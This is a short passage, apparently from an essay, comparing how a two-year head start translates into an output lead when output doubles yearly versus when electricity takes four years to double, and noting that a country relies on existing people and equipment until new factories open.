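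When output doubles every year, a country that starts two years early produces four times as much as its rival. During the slow start, if electricity takes four years to double, the same lead would give it only about 40 per cent more. Until the new factories open, the country has to police its streets and fight its wars with the people and equipment it already has.
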